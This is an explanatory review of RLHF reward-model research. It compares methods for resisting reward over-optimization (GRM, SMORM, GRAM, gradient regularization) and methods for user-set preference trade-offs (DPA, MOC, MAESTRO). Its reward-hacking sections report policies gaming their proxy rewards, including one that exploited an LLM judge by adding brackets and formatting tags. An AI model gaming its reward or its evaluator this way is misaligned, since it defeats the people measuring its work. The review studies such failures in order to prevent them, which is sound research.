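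The gold judge is a model that started from the same Mistral model as the 7-billion-parameter proxies, so it may share some of their errors. A policy that exploited a shared error would appear to improve. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a related limit of its own gold judge, which agreed with labels based on people's votes for 79% of held-out pairs of stories. Because those stories were already in the dataset, the result does not establish that the judge would agree with people about what a policy writes after optimization.

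As a separate check, GPT-4o compared answers to 100 prompts from policies trained with PPO, using either GRM or the ordinary reward model. The GRM-trained policy won 68% of comparisons and lost 27% with 2-billion-parameter reward models, and won 73% and lost 21% with 7-billion-parameter ones. These margins are clear, but the losing policy had already over-optimized, so they do not prove that training with GRM improved on the original policy.

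### A rival team's retest

Zhang and colleagues, from Pennsylvania State University and Amazon, repeated these experiments while proposing a competing method called SMORM. Like GRM, SMORM adds a second output layer that reads the same hidden states as the reward head. Its second layer predicts separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SMORM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \big\|\hat{\mathbf{r}}(x,y) - \mathbf{r}\big\|^2$$

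where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the list of predicted attribute scores and $\mathbf{r}$ is the list given by annotators. The idea is that hidden states that can predict several attributes will make the overall score harder to exploit. After training, the reward head can be used alone.

Zhang and colleagues support this with a theorem. If the features separating chosen from rejected answers are also associated with higher attribute scores, then

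$$r_{\text{attributes}}(x,y) \ge c\,r_{\text{overall}}(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

for constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$, where $r_{\text{attributes}}$ is the average predicted attribute score. When $c$ is positive, a high overall score guarantees some minimum for that average. The guarantee covers SMORM's own predictions, however, so it does not rule out bad answers that score well on both output layers.

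They tested GRM with the same policy, gold reward model and PPO settings as Yang and colleagues, again without a KL penalty. When the training data and test prompts both came from Unified-Feedback, GRM's gold score rose quickly under PPO and then fell. Under best-of-n sampling with a 2-billion-parameter proxy, it rose slowly and levelled off. SMORM's gold score kept rising in both tests.

The fall under PPO contradicts the original result, and the difference is hard to explain because both teams used the same PPO settings. They may have drawn different training samples or trained their reward models differently. Either way, GRM's resistance to over-optimization seems less reliable than it did from the 2024 curves.

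In a harder version, the reward models learned from Skywork80K, a different preference dataset, while the test prompts still came from Unified-Feedback. GRM's gold score rose under PPO but fell under best-of-n sampling when the proxies had 2 billion parameters. In that best-of-n test, GRM also did worse than the ordinary reward model. With 7-billion-parameter proxies, neither GRM nor the ordinary model showed clear over-optimization, though SMORM had higher gold scores.

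When GPT-4o compared responses to 500 prompts, policies trained with SMORM also beat GRM-trained policies 69.5% of the time when the reward models were trained on 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, and 65.7% of the time with 400,000 pairs. They beat policies trained with the ordinary reward model more often, 75.7% and 71.3% of the time. This suggests that GRM still produced better policies than the ordinary model did.

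SMORM was trained on attribute scores that GRM did not use. In the test with Skywork80K, Zhang and colleagues used attribute scores only for answers that were also in the preference data, so SMORM had extra labels but no extra answers. In the ranking experiments, they also trained it on separate attribute datasets with 20,000 or 240,000 scored answers. These comparisons show that attribute labels help, but not which method makes better use of the same data.

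Their ranking results also put SMORM ahead of GRM, at 77.4% to 75.1% on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 preference pairs. But that GRM score matches none of the three versions in the original GRM paper, where the default version scored 78.7%, which would put GRM ahead.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that GRM is unstable because predicting text conflicts with scoring answers. When they varied the weight of the text-generation loss from 0.01 to 10, GRM scored between about 45% and 65% on RewardBench, below the ordinary reward model at every setting. But in their main results table, which takes its GRM figures from the original paper, most versions of GRM beat the ordinary model.

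The choice of weights may explain the conflict. Yang and colleagues had already found 0.1 too high. Zhang and colleagues describe the extra loss as next-token prediction, which usually means standard SFT, and GRM's default is roughly equivalent to standard SFT with a weight of 0.001. If they used standard SFT, even their smallest weight was about ten times GRM's default. Their experiment would then show that GRM needs a small, carefully chosen weight, but not that it fails at the recommended one. SMORM beat the ordinary model over most of the same range, which is a practical advantage.

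### Independent tests and other remedies

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) come closest to independently replicating GRM's ranking results. They added GRM's SFT loss to ordinary reward models built from two Llama models and trained on 400,000 Unified-Feedback pairs. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Test data | 8B, ordinary | 8B, with GRM's loss | 3B, ordinary | 3B, with GRM's loss |
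|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 69.3 | 72.7 | 68.3 | 65.6 |
| RewardBench | 74.1 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 71.2 |
| HHH-Alignment | 76.0 | 79.7 | 76.1 | 72.4 |

On all three tests, GRM's loss helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one, an effect Wang, Gan and colleagues call "model-dependent". Size alone cannot explain this, since Yang and colleagues saw gains with a 2-billion-parameter model. An unsuitable weight for the text-generation loss is one possible cause, but Wang, Gan and colleagues do not report the weight they used.

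Their own method, GRAM, also uses text generation to help a reward model generalize, but does so before preference training. It first trains a language model to write two answers to each prompt, which requires no preference labels. It then trains the model to name the better of two given answers to a prompt. GRAM scored 85.1% on RewardBench with the 8-billion-parameter model and 83.6% with the smaller one.

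The researchers also used these reward models for PPO, and GPT-4 compared the resulting policies' answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The starting policy won 4.6% of comparisons. Training against the model with GRM's loss raised this to only 5.3%, while training against GRAM raised it to 12.6%. The researchers report no win rate for the ordinary reward model, so the experiment cannot show whether GRM's loss improved on it. A follow-up paper, *GRAM-R²* (2025), has the reward model reason about the answers before judging them. The paper reports less over-optimization under PPO, but names no GRM model in its comparisons.

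Other researchers leave the reward model alone and change how the policy learns. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that undeserved high scores often form sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy changes its reward a great deal. Their method steers training toward flatter regions by maximizing

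$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\big\|^2$$

where $J$ is the policy's average proxy reward, $\phi$ stands for its weights, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla_\phi J$ measures how steeply the reward changes as the weights change.

They trained policies of three sizes against reward models and had GPT-4.1 Nano compare the policies' answers with reference answers. The 3-billion-parameter policy won 44.2% of comparisons with no penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. The gradient penalty also did best at the two smaller sizes.

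Ackermann and colleagues also tested the gradient penalty on school mathematics, where the answers are known, so no gold reward model is needed. A small language model judged a policy's solutions during training. Training without a penalty reduced the policy's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 55.5% and training with the gradient penalty raised it to 67.8%. In a similar run with a smaller policy and no penalty, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding brackets and formatting tags.

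If a reward model gives undeserved high scores across a broad, flat region, the gradient penalty could steer the policy into it. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this happen in their experiments. They also did not test GRM, so it remains unknown whether a more generalizable reward model would improve a policy trained with the penalty.

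## How does Directional Preference Alignment let users set trade-offs?

DPA scores several qualities of an answer separately and lets the user decide how much each one counts. Wang and colleagues motivate it with an example in which three users compare a longer and a shorter answer. Two users prefer the longer answer, so an ordinary reward model learns to rank it higher, even though the third user prefers the shorter one. One sentence in the paper reverses these preferences, which contradicts its explanation that the outvoted user likes concise answers.

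This is a majority overriding a minority, though Wang and colleagues call it a Condorcet paradox, a term from voting theory. A Condorcet paradox requires the majority's preferences to form a cycle. Suppose three users rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no single score can match the majority's choice on every pair. With only two answers, a single score can match the majority's choice, but not the preference of the user who disagrees.

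### A preference as a direction

A multi-objective reward model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a list of scores, one for each attribute:

$$r(x,y) = \big(r_1(x,y), \dots, r_k(x,y)\big)$$

DPA represents a user's preference as a list of weights $v = (v_1,\dots,v_k)$ whose squares add up to one. The answer's overall score for that user is the weighted sum

$$R(x,v,y) = v\cdot r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

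Geometrically, $v$ is an arrow of length one, and the score measures how far the answer lies along it. Fixing the length doesn't change how answers rank, which depends only on the arrow's direction, because doubling every weight would simply double every score.

Take two invented answers, each with scores for helpfulness and verbosity out of 100.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Score with v = (1, 0) | Score with v = (0.8, −0.6) |
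|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| B | 62 | 35 | 62 | 28.6 |

A user who cares only about helpfulness gets A, and a user who also dislikes length gets B. The ratio of the weights sets the minimum gain in helpfulness that justifies an extra point of verbosity. With $v = (0.8, -0.6)$, that minimum is 0.75 points. A is 25 points more verbose than B but only 8 points more helpful, which is 0.32 points of helpfulness per point of verbosity, so B wins. The winner changes from A to B once the arrow turns about 18 degrees away from pure helpfulness.

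The size of a point depends on the ratings it is based on. In the paper's code repository, RLHFlow's *Directional Preference Alignment* (2024), one step on the raters' five-step verbosity scale equals 20 points. So with the same weights, an answer that raters would rate one step more verbose has to be 15 points more helpful to make up for it.

### Training one model for every direction

Wang and colleagues built their reward model from Mistral-7B and gave it ten outputs. Five predict the ratings in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated 37,000 answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The other five predict the ratings in UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. Training minimizes the squared error between the outputs and these ratings, as it does for SMORM's attribute layer.

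Wang and colleagues added an ordinary language-modeling loss, much like GRM's text-generation loss, because it improved accuracy and they noticed no drawbacks. For DPA they used only two quantities from the ten outputs, HelpSteer's verbosity attribute and a helpfulness score that averages four UltraFeedback attributes (instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness).

The policy $\pi_\theta$ sees both the prompt and the direction. Training maximizes its average score over prompts and over a range of possible users:

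$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{v}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,v)}\big[v\cdot r(x,y)\big]$$

The directions run from 0 degrees, which rewards only helpfulness, to −45 degrees, where a point of verbosity lowers the reward as much as a point of helpfulness raises it. Wang and colleagues left out positive weights on verbosity because the two scores tend to rise together, so rewarding helpfulness already makes answers longer.

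A side effect of this choice is that users whose preferences fall within DPA's range can outvote one another but cannot form a Condorcet cycle. As the direction turns through 45 degrees, any two answers swap places in the ranking at most once. A cycle would require the user with the middle direction to disagree with both of the others about some pair, so that pair would have to swap twice.

To optimize the policy, Wang and colleagues chose rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which turns best-of-n sampling into training data. They considered PPO unstable and too demanding of memory. A normal round goes as follows:

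1. Draw five random directions for each prompt.
2. Write each direction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, and generate 16 answers.
3. Score the 16 answers with $v\cdot r$ and keep the best one.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the SFT model on the kept answers, each with its direction in the system prompt.

The method generates 80 answers to each prompt and keeps five. The training data pairs the same prompt with different answers for different directions, so the model can learn how the numbers that specify a direction should change its writing.

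Because the SFT model had not been trained on numerical preferences, Wang and colleagues generated the first round's answers using a model trained with SteerLM, an earlier method for steering answers with numbers. They ran four rounds, each taking about 60 hours of GPU time, and alternated between two halves of the prompts so that the policy never generated answers to prompts it had just trained on. They also made original UltraFeedback answers about 15% of each round's data to limit the alignment tax, which Lin had studied earlier.

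In the released model, the user enters the weights for helpfulness and verbosity as whole numbers. RLHFlow recommends a helpfulness weight between 71 and 100, which matches the training range, and suggests choosing an angle first and calculating both weights from it. For example, an angle of −15 degrees gives weights of 97 for helpfulness and −26 for verbosity.

### Directions compared with targets and merged models

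SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues published in 2023, also puts numbers into the prompt, but they are target scores. It trains a language model to reproduce answers given their ratings, and the user then requests ratings for a new answer. Users can request a combination of ratings that no answer can achieve. In Wang and colleagues' example, a user asks for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1, but a very short text may not summarize the play well. The model has then seen no such answer in training, so its output becomes unpredictable.

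A direction avoids this problem because, for any prompt, some answer scores highest along it. But a direction doesn't set a length, so users may have to try a few values before they get what they want. In the paper's illustration, the DPO-trained model summarizes the play in 869 characters, and DPA with $v = (0.8, -0.6)$ does it in 140. RLHFlow's example for almost the same request uses the milder setting of −15 degrees, and the answer is more than 1,200 characters long.

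Rewarded soups, from Ramé and colleagues (2023), use a different approach. They train a separate model $\theta_i$ for each objective and average the models' weights in the proportions the user chooses:

$$\theta(v) = \sum_i v_i\,\theta_i$$

Averaging models requires storing $k$ language models and computing a new average for every new preference. The averaged model is also never trained on the requested trade-off. DPA needs only one language model, and users can change the preference by editing a few characters in the prompt.

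### Results depend on the judge

Wang and colleagues compared DPA with Zephyr-β, a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO. Both started from the same SFT model and used UltraFeedback, but DPA's reward model was also trained on HelpSteer's human ratings.

Lin and his colleagues generated answers to 2,000 held-out UltraFeedback prompts under ten preference directions and plotted average helpfulness against average verbosity. The curve estimates the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where one objective can't improve without another getting worse. From the first training round on, DPA scored higher on helpfulness than the SFT model, DPO and SteerLM at comparable verbosity. Each further round moved DPA's curve outward.

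The same reward model that selected DPA's training answers also scored the answers in this test, so the scores are proxy rewards. The test is good evidence that the numbers in the prompt steer the model along the reward model's scales, but weak evidence that DPA's answers are better than DPO's.

DPA did less well with an outside judge on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-turbo's own answers. DPA beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues plot the results without listing the numbers, and the chart covers win rates from about 5% to 12% and average answer lengths from about 400 to 1,800 characters. They suggest that their reward model and GPT-4-turbo have different preferences, and that fitting one closely doesn't guarantee success with the other.

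AlpacaEval is also an awkward test for DPA because its judge, GPT-4-turbo, isn't given the direction the user chose and applies the same standard to every answer. LLM judges often favor longer answers, so a concise answer could lose even if it is exactly what the user requested. Neither experiment had people choose a direction and then say whether they liked the result.

The main limitation Wang and colleagues state is that DPA depends on its reward model. If that model is biased, DPA may amplify the bias, and if it fails to recognize harmful content, the policy may produce it. In one example from RLHFlow's instructions, human raters gave a list of synonyms for "beautiful" a verbosity of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the reward model predicted about 1.3. That error is 14 points on DPA's scale, enough to reverse many close comparisons.

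### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

Even with accurate scores, a weighted sum can make some reasonable answers impossible to select. If we add a third answer, C, to the earlier example, with helpfulness 65 and verbosity 50, it is more helpful than B and less verbose than A, so neither beats it on both counts. But C never wins, because it beats A only when the penalty for each point of verbosity is more than 0.5 points of helpfulness, and it beats B only when the penalty is below 0.2.

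C lies in a dent in the front, called a non-convex region. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that weighted sums often fail to find solutions there. Missing C is a smaller loss when results are averaged over many answers. A policy that picked A 60% of the time and B otherwise would have the same average verbosity as C and an average helpfulness of 66.8. But a random mixture of long and short answers doesn't help a user who wants a medium-length answer every time.

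He and colleagues propose Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which also trains one language model with the preference in its prompt. Its weights $p$ are never negative and add up to one. In simplified form, with $\bar r$ for the policy's average rewards, MOC maximizes

$$c_1\,(p\cdot\bar r) - c_2\max\big\{0,\ \mathrm{MSE}(\bar r,\,p) - \varphi\big\}$$

The second term penalizes the policy when the mean squared error between the rewards and the weights exceeds a tolerance $\varphi$. This pushes the policy toward the requested balance even where a weighted sum alone would lead to an extreme. MOC recalculates $c_1$ and $c_2$ during training to find an update that improves both terms. The weights also serve as target rewards, somewhat as in SteerLM, although missing them only incurs a penalty.

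In a small simulated task where an agent can catch fish or gather wood, an agent trained using PPO with a weighted sum tended to pursue one resource and neglect the other, while MOC's results followed the requested proportions.

The language model experiments used hypervolume, the size of the region that a method's results dominate. For humor against helpfulness, MOC reached 14.2, compared with 6.8 for separate PPO models trained on weighted sums and 6.1 for rewarded soups. For harmlessness against helpfulness, the figures were 10.2, 9.0 and 8.9. MOC covered eleven weightings and the separate models covered five, which gives MOC some advantage on this measure. Reward models scored the outputs here too, and the main experiments did not include DPA.

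### Which directions should training cover?

DPA draws its training directions evenly from a fixed range. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) show in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that such a choice can matter a great deal. They trained policies on three fixed distributions of weights. The one concentrated on balanced weights worked best for harmlessness against helpfulness but worst for humor against helpfulness. None of the three worked well for both pairs, and developers can't know in advance which weights will be hard to serve.

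Their method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution during training. It solves

$$\max_\theta\ \min_\alpha\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[w\cdot \bar r(\theta,w)\big]$$

where $w$ is the user's list of weights, $\bar r(\theta,w)$ is the policy's average reward when it receives those weights, and $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random weights that add up to one. The values in $\alpha$ control which weights come up most often. MAESTRO alternates between shifting $\alpha$ toward the weights that the policy currently serves worst and improving the policy with PPO. Using a distribution, and not just the single worst preference, keeps the training from jumping abruptly between preferences.

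MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives tested. On one task, it took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.53 for rewarded soups and 101.94 for eleven separately trained models. For one pair of objectives, Lee and colleagues also rescored existing answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while the results of another single-model method, Rewards-in-Context, fell sharply. DPA's validation test did not include such a check. MAESTRO still uses a weighted sum. The five methods in the comparison do not include DPA or MOC.

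MAESTRO was tested with at most three objectives and DPA with two. Adding objectives makes coverage harder, since five random directions per prompt sample a space of ten attributes far more sparsely than they sample a 45-degree arc.

A user may also request a direction that training did not include. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy that needs no retraining, using the released DPA model. They generate one answer for each of five directions within 30 degrees of the user's, then keep the answer that scores best by the user's weights. The baseline generates five answers from the user's exact direction and selects among them in the same way.

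All their test directions, from +10 to +45 degrees, reward verbosity, so they lie outside DPA's training range. The table shows how often judges preferred the neighborhood method's answers on prompts from HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer.

| Judge | +20 degrees | +45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 57.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 60.9% |
| Human raters (majority of three) | 50.6% | 72.1% |

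The human raters saw almost no difference at +20 degrees but a large one at +45. This is consistent with DPA following instructions less reliably far from its training range. Mao and colleagues' proof that their method helps assumes that nearby directions produce better answers by the user's own standard, which is itself in question.

There may also be an error in the selection step. Mao and colleagues say they used the reward model's sixth output as verbosity, but RLHFlow lists verbosity fifth and UltraFeedback's overall score sixth. If their code matches their description, both methods chose answers by overall quality instead of length. The judges' comparisons would still be valid, but they would not test the selection rule in the theory.

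### Who should choose the weights?

To set trade-offs numerically, users have to know what numbers they want. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) doubt that users do, giving the example of someone who has to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness before asking about a sensitive political topic. They also argue that DPA's random training directions waste computing power on combinations that don't suit the prompt.

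Their solution is a small network that predicts weights from the prompt. Its training targets come from answers that people preferred in existing data. Several reward models score each preferred answer $y^+$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$w_k^* = \frac{e^{r_k(x,y^+)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j(x,y^+)/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. The predicted weights can replace random directions during training or serve as a default when a user doesn't specify weights.

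The targets rest on the assumption that a preferred answer scores highest on what people cared about. That may not hold, since a cake recipe would score high on harmlessness even if nobody had considered its safety. The network also takes only the prompt as input, so it gives the same default weights to everyone who asks the same question. The one user of the three in Wang and colleagues' example who wants a short answer would still have to say so.
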